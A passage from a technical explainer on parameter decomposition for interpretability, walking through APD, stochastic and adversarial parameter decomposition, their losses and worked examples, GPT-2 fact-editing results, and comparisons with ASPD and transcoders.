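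To exclude such cases, they use the strict definition of an inactive component, which requires the output to stay the same under every combination of full and partial ablations. The expert networks would normally fail this requirement, because adding half of the leftover component to an expert gives weights that were never trained to do anything. But APD only estimates from attributions whether the requirement is met, and none of the three losses tests it directly.

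APD made a subtler mistake of this kind on a network that uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input feature. It split the neurons' output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per feature. Although these add up to the correct weights, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by three of the same researchers, concludes that the matrix is really a single rank-50 component that every feature uses, and attributes the mistake to a badly chosen k.

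The average number of components needed per input supports this diagnosis. Inputs had one active feature on average, and about 63% had at least one. If each active feature needs its own component, and the shared component is needed whenever any feature is active, the correct decomposition uses about 1.63 components per input. Braun and colleagues had set k to 1.28, which is too low for that decomposition. The argument against feature splitting therefore depends on choosing k well.

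How APD divides a network also depends on the data. In the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked Sharkey, one of the method's developers, whether APD would treat a car's speedometer and steering wheel as one mechanism, since both are in use whenever the car is moving. Sharkey agreed that the inputs must include cases that distinguish the mechanisms. He also thought it possible that networks trained on modular addition use all their mechanisms on every input, in which case APD would return the original network, covering all the weights but explaining nothing.

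### Choosing k

In the same 100-function network, k = 1 matches the average number of active features, but many batches had more active features than available places at that setting, and more components came to handle two features each. At k = 1.28, there were usually more places than active features, and the method filled the extra places by spreading the computation for some features over several components.

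In a two-layer version of the network, limiting components to rank one in each layer largely fixed both problems. That limit would also rule out a true component of higher rank, such as the rank-50 one.

Sharkey told Filan that the team had searched for values of k that gave the known mechanisms. This is reasonable for showing that the method can work, but it is impossible for a network whose mechanisms are unknown. Filan suggested that minimum description length should determine k. Sharkey replied that the shortest description depends on how much output error and complexity one will accept, so he expected a trade-off curve, not a single best answer.

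Braun and colleagues report that the weights on the three losses affected the outcome even more than k did. Their weight on simplicity ranged from 0.7 to 20 across the toy networks.

### Shrinkage, biases and hidden activations

In two toy networks that store features in superposition, the learned components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 7% and 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect a trade-off between the simplicity penalty and the output error. Shrinking an active component always reduces the penalty, and shrinking it a little increases the error only slightly. The sum constraint doesn't prevent this, because components meant for other mechanisms can hold the missing weight.

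APD also doesn't decompose the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its results. It puts them all in a single component that is always on. In the superposition networks, each feature's bias helps to suppress interference from other features, so strictly speaking it belongs to that feature's mechanism. One could treat the biases as an extra column in each weight matrix and decompose them with the rest, but Braun and colleagues left this for later work.

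Another problem is that the minimality loss compares only outputs, so the selected components could reach the right output by a different computation. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained them to match the original network's hidden activations. But matching every hidden value would be too strict. Suppose inactive components push a neuron's input to −0.3 in the original network, and the input is 0 without them. A ReLU turns both into 0, so the difference is harmless, but a loss on the values before the ReLU would penalise a correct decomposition for it. Braun and colleagues matched the values after the ReLU in the networks that compute 100 functions, and say that finding a principled rule for what to match is still an open problem.

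### When the slope misleads

The method uses attributions to choose which components to train on each input, so a bad estimate can distort the whole decomposition. Attributions are least reliable where the output has levelled off. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and one component supplies the entire score difference of 10 in favour of the first. The head gives that token 99.995% of its attention, and the slope of attention with respect to the score difference is about 0.000045. The estimated effect of removing the component is therefore 10 × 0.000045, or 0.00045. Actually removing it would reduce the attention from almost 1 to 0.5, which is about 1,100 times the estimated change. One commenter on Apollo Research's post thought it was backwards that an attribution method would overlook what a network has learned to do most reliably.

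It is unclear how much this harmed APD's own results, since the toy networks contain no attention heads. The developers had also tried measuring components' effects by removing them one at a time, and noticed little difference from using gradients. They did this mostly on a small hand-coded network, where gradients had caused a lot of trouble, as Sharkey told Filan. If exact removal did no better there, inaccurate gradients were probably not the main problem. Removing components one at a time also misses redundant parts, as it does in circuit search.

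The developers' first priority for the next version was to replace attributions with masks that they would train along with the components.

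## Stochastic parameter decomposition

Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey followed this plan and published the result in June 2025 as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Like APD, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) aims for parts that sum to the network's weights, with as few as possible in use on any input. Its parts are rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory than the whole weight vectors APD uses. Small trained networks predict which subcomponents each input needs, so users no longer have to choose k. SPD checks these predictions with random ablations instead of gradient estimates.

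### Smaller parts, and more of them

A subcomponent consists of two vectors, V and U. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with V to get a single number, h, and outputs U multiplied by h. Subcomponents need far less memory than APD components. For the four-layer language model with 28 million decomposable weights, 10,000 APD components would require storing 280 billion numbers. A subcomponent of one of that model's MLP matrices has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 subcomponents require at most about 38 million.

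The user sets how many subcomponents each matrix gets, and this number can exceed both the matrix's rows and its columns. Extra pieces can shorten the explanation of each input. Take this matrix, and suppose that each input has only one nonzero number:

```
| 1  0  1 |
| 0  1  1 |
```

Two pieces are enough to build the matrix. If those pieces are its two rows, the first two inputs need one piece each and the third needs both, for an average of 4/3 pieces per input. If the matrix is split into its three columns instead, every input needs one piece.

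When there are more pieces than columns, the directions that the pieces read cannot all be at right angles, so an input meant for one piece also triggers others. Those other pieces can be removed only if a later step discards what they write. For example, in the scheme where one number stores feature A as a positive value and feature B as a negative one, one piece passes the number to neuron A and another passes its negative to neuron B. When A is present at strength 0.7, neuron B receives −0.7, which its ReLU turns into 0. Removing some or all of the second piece raises neuron B's input toward 0, but its output stays at 0.

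In this example, a single subcomponent that feeds both neurons would also be rank one, and each input would still need just one subcomponent, so SPD does not favor separating the two features. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in later decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether h was strongly positive or strongly negative.

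### Predicting what an input needs

Each subcomponent has a causal importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. It should be possible to remove any fraction of the subcomponent up to 1 − g without changing the output. This means any amount if g is 0, up to 5% if g is 0.95, and none if g is 1.

Measuring g directly would mean trying every combination of ablations on every input, so SPD trains a very small MLP for each subcomponent to predict g. In the toy networks, this MLP passes the number h through one hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A hard limit has zero slope outside that range, which could stall training, so the developers gave it a slight slope there.

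The prediction then sets the range of a random ablation mask:

```
m = g + (1 − g) · r,     with r drawn uniformly from 0 to 1
```

If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask is r, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.6 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The value g is the lowest the mask can take, and the actual mask is usually higher. If SPD used g itself as the mask, the small MLPs could take over part of the computation by turning each piece up or down to suit each input. The decomposed network could then give the right answers using a different method from the original network. Because the masks are random, the decomposed network can't rely on any piece being off.

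*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that the predictor can in principle be arbitrarily complex, because it only determines which ablations to allow. In methods that train a dictionary of activations, a very powerful encoder would make it unclear whether the network itself represents the features that the encoder finds.

The simple predictor is limited because its only input is h. A subcomponent may write a large value that a later layer discards. Because the subcomponent's MLP receives no direct information about that layer, it may mark the subcomponent as important when it isn't. The developers suggested giving the predictor information from the whole network, and Bushnaq and colleagues later did so.

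### The losses

SPD trains the subcomponents and the predictors together on four losses. D is again a distance between outputs, and N is the number of weights.

```
faithfulness    =  (1/N) Σ over all weights of ( W − Σ_c U_c V_c )²
reconstruction  =  D( output with every matrix masked, original output )
layerwise       =  the same distance with one matrix masked at a time, averaged
minimality      =  Σ over all subcomponents of g^p

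total loss      =  faithfulness + β₁ · reconstruction + β₂ · layerwise + β₃ · minimality
```

Masking every matrix at once makes the reconstruction loss noisy, so the developers added the layerwise version. Without the minimality loss, the predictors could set every g to 1, so that nothing is ablated and the reconstruction is perfect.

A small example shows how the reconstruction loss and the importance penalty balance. Suppose one subcomponent supplies 3 units of an output and nothing else can replace it. With mask m, the output is too low by 3(1 − m), which equals 3(1 − g)(1 − r). Averaged over r, the squared error is 3(1 − g)². If p and β₁ are both 1, and we ignore the layerwise loss, training minimises 3(1 − g)² + β₃g, which gives g = 1 − β₃/6. With β₃ at 0.06, g is 0.99, close to the correct value of 1. With β₃ at 3, g is 0.5, and the reconstruction is less accurate. A subcomponent with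 no effect on the output has only the penalty, so its g falls to 0 for any positive β₃. The developers recommend checking that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs, since β₃ is probably too high if they don't.

The minimality loss also avoids two problems of earlier methods. It penalises g rather than the size of the weights, so it doesn't push components to be too short, as APD did. It also doesn't reward splitting a part in two. In a sparse dictionary with a squared penalty, replacing one latent of strength 1 with two of strength 0.5 lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5. In SPD, both halves of an important subcomponent would have to stay fully on, so the penalty would rise from 1 to 2.

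### One training step

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and store its outputs and the activations that enter each matrix.
2. Compute h for every subcomponent on every input, and use the small MLPs to predict g.
3. Draw a random r for every subcomponent and input, and calculate the masks.
4. Rebuild every matrix from its masked subcomponents, run the network with them, and compare the outputs with the original ones.
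5. Do the same with the masks applied to one matrix at a time, leaving the other matrices' subcomponents fully on.
6. Add up the losses, and adjust U, V and the small MLPs to reduce the total.

The developers found that one random draw per step was enough. A network with L matrices therefore takes L + 2 runs per step, or 26 for a model with 24 matrices.

APD trained only the components it selected for an input to reproduce the output, so a component it wrongly left out got no correction. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is almost always partly on. If turning it on changes the output, training on the reconstruction loss raises its importance or changes its weights. SPD's developers attribute some of its greater stability to this.

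### Why removing everything together is not enough

Random masks test whether unimportant parts are removable in any combination, which is stricter than removing them all together. Recall that removing two parts that cancel changes nothing, although removing just one does. Partial masks also expose such a pair. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3:

| Mask on the +3 part | Mask on the −3 part | Net effect |
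|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose two parts contribute 3 and −3 to an output, so that they cancel. Masks of 0.9 and 0.2 leave 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1. If both importances are 0, the average squared error over all random masks is 1.5, so training will push both importances up. Bushnaq and colleagues count both parts as important. This seems right, because editing either one would shift the output, and an explanation that left them out would not predict that.

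Redundant parts pose the opposite problem, because either can be removed but not both. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares SPD to Jenga, in which players remove blocks without toppling the tower. In the OR gate that caused trouble for circuit search, the output is 1 as long as the two heads' contributions add up to at least 1. SPD can meet this threshold by giving one head an importance of 1 and the other 0, or by giving each 0.5, and the minimality loss determines which it favors. With p at 2, the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the even split and 1 for keeping a single head, so both heads appear in the explanation. With p below 1, keeping one head gives the lower loss, and the explanation omits the other, just as ACDC did. An importance of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the output would change if only that part were removed, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*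 notes that a network may compensate for the missing part.

Random masks also give weak evidence about rare combinations. Suppose 50 parts each add 0.03 to an output and 50 others each subtract 0.03. Independent random masks produce a typical error of about 0.09, which looks negligible. Turning all the positive parts on and all the negative ones off produces an error of 1.5, but random masks almost never come close to that combination. Adversarial parameter decomposition therefore searches for masks that cause large errors.

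### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme counterexample to show what the stricter rule excludes. For each training input, they invent a component that gives the right output on that input and declare it important only there. They then add one more component, equal to the network's weights minus all the invented ones. The components sum to the original weights, and each input needs only one of them, but they amount to a table of memorised answers that one could write down without looking inside the network.

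In a version with two weights, a network computes a·x + b, with a = 2 and b = 0, so it doubles its input. The training inputs are 1 and 3.

| Component | a | b | Declared important on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up for input 1 | 0 | 2 | Input 1 |
| Made up for input 3 | 0 | 6 | Input 3 |
| Remainder | 2 | −8 | No input |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | |

The component made up for input 1 correctly gives 0 × 1 + 2 = 2 on that input, and the one made up for input 3 correctly gives 6 on its own. But neither component multiplies anything, and neither gives the right answer on a new input such as 2.

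This decomposition passes when the unimportant components are all off or all on, but fails in between. On input 1, a mask of 0.5 on the component for input 3 and a mask of 0.1 on the remainder give a = 0.2 and b = 2 + 3 − 0.8 = 4.2, so the output is 4.4 instead of 2. The correct decomposition has a single component with a = 2 and b = 0, so no other mask could change the output.

The APD paper described a similar failure, in which each task has its own separately trained expert network, and excluded it by definition. SPD improves on this by testing for the failure during training.

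### Combining explanations

The same rule lets researchers merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of larger parts of the network. Suppose the components in a set S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. If unimportant components are removable in any combination, then:

```
f(x₁, S₁) ≈ f(x₁, S₁ ∪ S₂)     and     f(x₂, S₂) ≈ f(x₂, S₁ ∪ S₂)
```

Here f(x, S) is the network's output on x with only the components in S switched on. Any component in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so the rule covers leaving it on while removing the other unimportant components.

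The lookup table does not meet this condition. The components for each input give the correct output when switched on alone, but switching on those for inputs 1 and 3 together gives a = 0 and b = 8, so the network outputs 8 on both inputs instead of 2 and 6.

The most important argument for the stricter rule in whole-network decomposition may be that it helps explanations remain valid when merged. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine explaining a model's behaviour on single inputs, merging those explanations into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and working up to the entire model. A circuit search that removes everything outside each circuit at once doesn't ensure that two circuits will still work when combined. But SPD only approximately checks a sample of ablation combinations, and small errors could add up over many mergers. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness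 merging requires, but they suggest aiming for robustness to the ablations that researchers would realistically perform.

### Adapting the method to transformers

SPD's developers tested it only on toy networks without attention. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended it to transformers and changed how it predicts importance. A predictor that processes each token separately must give a subcomponent the same importance at two tokens if the model represents them identically at the relevant matrix. In the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", this could happen with the two occurrences of "bank", even though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore put a small single-head attention layer, which also receives information about token positions, in front of the predictors so that each one can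 take the rest of the text into account.

The attention layer slows training. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, the decomposition ran at 6 steps per second with the layer and 9 with the original predictor. Christensen and Smith used the layer on a toy transformer, where SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit. Their settings for GPT-2 small list a simpler predictor that uses the full activation vector at each token, so the GPT-2 results are not evidence for the attention layer.

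They also added losses to decompose GPT-2 small using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the network's weights are unused, and training can put new computation there. For instance, a few subcomponents in the last layer could learn to write "golf" directly, while the importances in all the other layers fall to zero. Such a decomposition gives the right answers with very few parts but doesn't show how GPT-2 produces them. On a large dataset, the shortcut would cause errors on all the other examples.

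Christensen and Smith kept the faithfulness loss unchanged but gave it a weight of one million. To block shortcuts, they introduced partial reconstruction losses, which replace a random subset of the layers with masked subcomponents and leave the rest of GPT-2 in its original form. This makes the shortcut unreliable, because the last layer is sometimes the original one, and at other times original layers elsewhere may conflict with the shortcut. They weighted these losses 100 times as heavily as the other reconstruction losses. They also used a version in which each mask is exactly g, to make the training signal less noisy.

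### What they located in GPT-2 small

The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents across the two sentences, which Christensen and Smith describe as a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. They caution against comparing this figure with figures from other methods, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still operates by spreading its attention evenly. Bushnaq and colleagues say the work covered a single layer of GPT-2 small, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to the whole model.

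Three subcomponents in the first layer's MLP stood out. Two were active only on the basketball sentence, one at "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and one at "Bryant", and the third was active only at "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original GPT-2's weights to remove the connection between the direction each subcomponent reads and the direction it writes. Removing the connection for "Woods" made "golf" much less likely. For "basketball", removing both connections produced the largest drop, perhaps because "Kobe" alone already suggests basketball. The edits had far less effect on the other sentence and on 100 unrelated facts.

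Christensen and Smith suggest that GPT-2 may store these facts in its first MLP, whereas earlier research had pointed to the middle layers. They argue that successfully editing a fact at some layer doesn't show that the fact is stored there. In the basketball example, GPT-2 still gave the right answer after they deleted the entire MLP where editing worked best.

The same caution applies to their own result. A first-layer subcomponent that is active on "Woods" might only help to identify the person, with later layers supplying the sport. Removing it would make "golf" less likely whether it stores the sport or only helps to identify Woods. They also report that the edited model still completes "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", but that prompt doesn't contain the token "Woods", so the subcomponent should not matter there. A better test would be whether the edited model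 still correctly completes prompts about other facts about Woods.

Whatever the subcomponents do, the experiment shows that SPD can find narrow, editable directions in a real language model, but it provides little evidence about how much of the model's computation such directions cover. Christensen and Smith chose two sentences in advance, so the experiment is closer to a targeted search than to a decomposition of the whole network. They acknowledge that their evaluation is qualitative and that the correct decomposition is rarely known, even for small transformers.

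### From subcomponents to components

SPD splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, but a mechanism can have a higher rank or extend over several layers. For example, a two-by-two matrix that copies its input unchanged is one mechanism of rank two. SPD has to split it into two subcomponents, which can lie along any two perpendicular directions, and neither means anything by itself. To recover the mechanism, someone has to notice that both subcomponents are important on the same inputs and add them together.

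*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* leaves the grouping of subcomponents into mechanisms implicit. Its developers knew the mechanisms of their toy networks and could see which subcomponents belonged together. Without grouping, the number of subcomponents doesn't equal the number of mechanisms, since a single rank-50 mechanism appears as 50 subcomponents. The minimality loss also penalizes each subcomponent separately, so it shares APD's bias towards mechanisms within one layer, as the developers acknowledge.

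Grouping can also change which parts count as important. If the +3 and −3 parts above belong to one component, they share a mask m, and their total is 3m − 3m = 0 for any m. The component can then be removed, even though SPD marks both subcomponents as important when it masks them separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that separate masks make the test stricter than necessary, and say it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

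The researchers later added an explicit step to group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token. This step can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens, such as the query and key pieces of an attention head that attends to an earlier word. They rarely used it because they could usually interpret the subcomponents one at a time.

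## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition in May 2026. They abbreviate it as VPD because APD already stood for their attribution-based method. They used it to decompose the four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier work of this kind had covered only toy networks and parts of GPT-2 small. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, learned importances and partial ablations. Its main additions are a search for the most damaging masks and a penalty on using any one subcomponent too often.

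### How weak a random test is

Suppose that 1,000 parts of a network are unimportant on some input. Half of them add 0.1 to an output and half subtract 0.1, so they cancel when all are on. A uniform random mask between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, which gives these shifts in the output:

```
random masks on all 1,000 parts:   0.1 × √(1,000 / 12)  ≈  0.9   (one standard deviation)
removing only the positive parts:  500 × 0.1            =  50
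```

The damaging combination is about 55 times as bad as a typical random one. For n parts of equal size, the ratio is √(3n), so random tests get weaker as the number of parts grows. The ratio was about 17 for the 100 parts in the SPD example. In the language model's decomposition, about 9,800 subcomponents don't matter on a typical token but do matter elsewhere. If their effects were equal in size and added up, the ratio for them would be about 170. Drawing more masks hardly helps. VPD's training run covered about 13 billion tokens, and in this example the largest shift in that many random draws would probably be only about 6.

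Bushnaq and colleagues report that random masks were enough for many toy networks but led to several pathologies in language models. A control decomposition they trained without the adversarial loss did much worse when they removed nearly all of every unimportant part. This may be because random masks, on average, leave unimportant parts half on, so most of them are almost never off at the same time during training.

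### Searching for damaging masks

As in SPD, the mask on a subcomponent with importance g is g + (1 − g)·r. SPD draws r at random between 0 and 1, whereas VPD adjusts it by gradient ascent, moving each r in the direction that increases the output error and resetting any value outside the range to the nearest limit. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, so changing r has no effect on it.

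Suppose a random start in the example shifts the output up by 0.9. Turning up any positive part or turning down any negative one would increase the error, so the first gradient points all 1,000 values of r toward the most damaging combination. But at the learning rate Bushnaq and colleagues used, one update typically moves each value by only about 0.01. Three updates would add about 3 to the shift, and moving a value from the middle of its range to either end would take about 50 updates.

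Fifty updates per batch of text would make training very slow, so Bushnaq and colleagues carry the values of r over from one batch to the next and call them persistent sources. Each token position in each of the batch's 64 passages has its own set of values. The values get three more updates with each new batch of text, so r can go from the middle of its range to the end in about 17 batches.

They acknowledge that this shortcut is not principled. Training could trap the search at a local maximum, where the error looks low even though much worse masks exist. To evaluate a decomposition, they therefore start from new values of r, take more steps, and use a single value per subcomponent for the whole batch. The finished decomposition is somewhat robust to 20 steps of this search but not at all robust to 160.

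A stronger search doesn't reveal redundant parts. In the OR gate, once one head has an importance of 1, the output stays at 1 whatever the search does to the other. The exponent p in VPD's importance penalty ends at 0.4, well below 1, so VPD would probably leave the backup head out of its explanation, as SPD does in that case.

### The five losses

```
adversarial  =  D( output with the most damaging masks found, original output )
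random       =  D( output with random masks, original output )
importance   =  average over tokens of  Σ_c g_c^p
frequency    =  average over tokens of  Σ_c g_c^p · log₂(1 + n_c)
remainder    =  (1/N) Σ over all weights of ( W − Σ_c U_c V_c )²

total loss   =  0.5 · adversarial  +  0.5 · random  +  0.0002 · importance
                +  0.0001 · frequency  +  10,000,000 · remainder
```

D is the KL divergence and N is the number of weights in the decomposed matrices. n_c is the sum of g_c^p over all tokens in the batch, which approximates the number of tokens on which subcomponent c is important.

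Bushnaq and colleagues kept the random masks because they prevent training from stalling early and from improving worst-case performance by making average performance worse. VPD masks a random selection of matrices at each token, from one to all 24, so a single run covers a wide range of tests, whereas SPD uses a separate run for each matrix.

The remainder, which makes the parts sum exactly to the original weights, has a fixed importance of 0, so the random and adversarial masks apply to it too. Suppose a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and its subcomponents add up to rows (1, 2) and (3, 3.9). The remainder holds the missing 0.1, and removing it changes the output for (0, 1) from (2, 4) to (2, 3.9). If this change affects the final output, the reconstruction losses push the 0.1 into the subcomponents during training.

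Unlike a subcomponent, the remainder can have a rank above one, so it could contain complicated computation that an imperfect search misses. Its size therefore has a separate penalty. By the end of training, the average squared weight in the remainder was only 0.0000024, but the penalty's coefficient of ten million meant that it made up 24 of the 24.6 points of total loss.

A single transformer, considerably larger than the model under study, predicts all the importances. It receives the inputs to every matrix at every token, including later tokens, whereas each of SPD's predictors in the toy networks received only the number h. The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, because a high p makes training easier and a low p comes closer to counting the important subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues also corrected a slight slope below 0 in SPD that had allowed negative masks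 and made training unstable.

Each training step begins as in SPD, with a run of the original model and a prediction of the importances. The rest of the step is:

1. Run the model with random masks on a random selection of matrices.
2. Update the persistent sources twice to increase the error, and run the model with the resulting masks.
3. Add up the losses. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the total, and update the sources a third time to increase the adversarial loss.

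### Why frequent use costs extra

A rank-one subcomponent can still implement more than one circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers of 21 neurons and only one circuit is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits start from, or write to, the same neurons, so the sum of each group is also a rank-one matrix. That sum is important whenever any of its eight circuits is, so merging them doesn't increase the importance loss.

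The frequency loss gives VPD a reason to separate such circuits. Suppose that a subcomponent is important on 1,000 tokens in a batch and that it merges two circuits, each of which matters on 500 of them. If every importance is 0 or 1, the totals over the batch are:

| | Importance | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One merged subcomponent | 1,000 | 1,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9,967 |
| One subcomponent per circuit | 1,000 | 2 × 500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 8,969 |
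| Two pieces that all 1,000 tokens need | 2,000 | 2 × 1,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 19,934 |

Separating the circuits reduces the frequency loss by about 10%. Cutting one circuit into two pieces that are always important together doubles both losses.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the logarithm mostly by experiment, but they also give an argument from description length. Writing down a subcomponent requires rounding its numbers, which adds a little error on every token that uses it. To keep the total error within a limit, a subcomponent used on more tokens needs more precise numbers. For example, if the error grows with the square of the rounding, a subcomponent used four times as often must be rounded half as coarsely, which takes one more bit per number. The number of bits therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of uses.

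The frequency loss also favours narrow subcomponents. A subcomponent that responds to all closing brackets could be split into one for each type of bracket, if the types lie along different directions in its input. The loss favours this split whether or not the network treats brackets as a single category. However, when the loss coefficient was too low, Bushnaq and colleagues got fewer subcomponents, which mixed unrelated functions. They are not confident that their penalty is the best choice, and they say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

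### When the search exploits noise

A search for the worst masks can also reject a good decomposition. A network in superposition can contain more circuits than neurons. Most of these circuits are inactive on any given input, but each still adds a little interference to the output. The 1,000 parts in the example could be such circuits. Their interference cancels in the original network, so a good explanation of this input would leave them out. An unrestricted search would still find the masks that shift the output by 50, and the decomposition could pass the test only by marking hundreds of the parts as important. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection themselves and say that requiring complete robustness seems too strict.

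Bushnaq and colleagues solve this by looking for flaws that recur across inputs, so they give each subcomponent the same r throughout an evaluation batch. Suppose the interference changes sign at random from one input to the next. Removing the 500 parts that are positive on one input shifts the output by 50 there, but typically by only about 1.6 on another input. By contrast, if one part adds 3 and another subtracts 3 on every input, removing the first shifts the output by 3 every time. Over a large enough batch, the second attack does more damage, so the search should favour it. Ideally, they would use the same values for the whole dataset, but that would take too much computation.

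They also consider someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology and might remove the subcomponents that are important only in biological text. They argue that this choice would be very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated input, and that if it did, the edited model would misbehave only on that input. They concede that the inactive circuits still contribute slightly to the output, and that an explanation without them is only *mostly* faithful.

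Bushnaq and colleagues don't know when the requirement starts to exclude good decompositions or how much robustness merging explanations needs. They suspect that substantially more robustness is achievable, so they don't dismiss the failure at 160 steps as noise. They suggest improving the search by directing it at combinations of subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the batch. This would be a more relevant test because merging explanations switches on exactly those subcomponents.

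Judging robustness by the ablations people will perform seems reasonable for editing, where the editor knows what to remove. It is less useful for supporting a claim that no part of a network does something dangerous, because that claim has to hold for inputs and combinations nobody planned for.

### What the decomposition contains

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the four-layer model on part of the Pile, a large public text dataset. They gave its 24 weight matrices 38,912 subcomponents in total, ranging from 512 for each query or key matrix to 3,584 for the second matrix of each MLP. By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, processing a token requires 205 of them, or 2.1%.

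| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive at the end | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, a token needs eight or nine subcomponents per matrix. Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so the 24 matrices have a combined rank of at most 18,432. VPD allows more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, but there are only about half as many live subcomponents as that maximum combined rank. If the matrices have full rank, some of their weights must be in dead subcomponents or in the remainder. The decomposition includes these weights in its sum but treats them as having almost no effect on the output.

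VPD leaves out the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors. The same table helps turn vectors into token scores at the end, so the decomposition doesn't explain either step.

VPD decomposes attention matrices like MLP matrices, and the resulting subcomponents typically span several heads. Goodfire describes a pair, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, that appears to make the model attend to the previous token. A circuit search over whole heads could not return such a pair. Both subcomponents are active on almost every token, so the frequency loss doesn't stop VPD from finding subcomponents that are used this often. But if several mechanisms in the same matrix were all necessary on every token, VPD would struggle to separate them, because no input would need one without the others.

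### Follow-up work and larger models

Some later work uses the same 67-million-parameter model. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms. Mayner had predicted that a measure based on output gradients would work best, but a measure of how strongly subcomponents are active together did better on toy networks with known mechanisms. In the hackathon project *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a researcher fine-tuned the model by changing selected subcomponents. Performance improved when the researcher changed just the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is encouraging evidence that the subcomponents capture something real, but it comes from a single exploratory case.

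Goodfire plans to apply VPD to larger models and expects the method to need further changes. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) still described VPD as difficult to scale. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. These tests do not show whether VPD can decompose a whole model the size of Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

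Cao and colleagues compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD learns a sparse set of features from the model's activations and uses each feature to switch one rank-one piece of a weight matrix on or off. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

In the interpretability test, a language model was given four text examples on which a piece was active and one example from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. On the Gemma matrix, its success rate was 62% for ASPD's pieces and 20% for VPD's, the same as guessing. VPD's pieces were also much more redundant. The average overlap between the tokens on which two pieces were active was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD improved its results, but they remained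 worse than ASPD's.

The result is a reason for caution about using VPD on larger models, but it doesn't settle which method is better. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD's learning rates and importance penalty usually need extensive tuning for each new model, so a comparison run by the developers of a rival method may understate how well VPD can perform. ASPD also doesn't require its pieces to sum to the original weights or to withstand partial ablation, after Cao and colleagues found that adding these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Its pieces could therefore be easier to interpret without matching the network's own computation more closely. In this respect ASPD resembles a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their formulation.

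## Transcoders and crosscoders trained on every layer

Researchers have trained transcoders for much larger models than they have used parameter decomposition on, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. But a transcoder only imitates the network's layers and may work differently from them.

### One substitute for each MLP

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders that each imitate a single MLP. If x is the MLP's input, then:

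```
latents   z      =  ReLU( W_enc · x + b_enc )
output    TC(x)  =  W_dec · z + b_dec

loss             =  ‖ MLP(x) − TC(x) ‖²  +  λ Σ_i z_i
```

Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The first term of the loss trains the transcoder to match the MLP's output, and the second penalises activation, so most latents are zero on any given input. The coefficient λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

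Transcoders developed from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the same activations they read. With autoencoders before and after an MLP, a researcher who wants to know how an early latent affects a later one still has to work through the MLP's neurons, whose slopes change with every input. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the direct effect of one latent on another is simple:

```
contribution of latent i to the input of latent j  =  z_i · ( decoder_i · encoder_j )
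```

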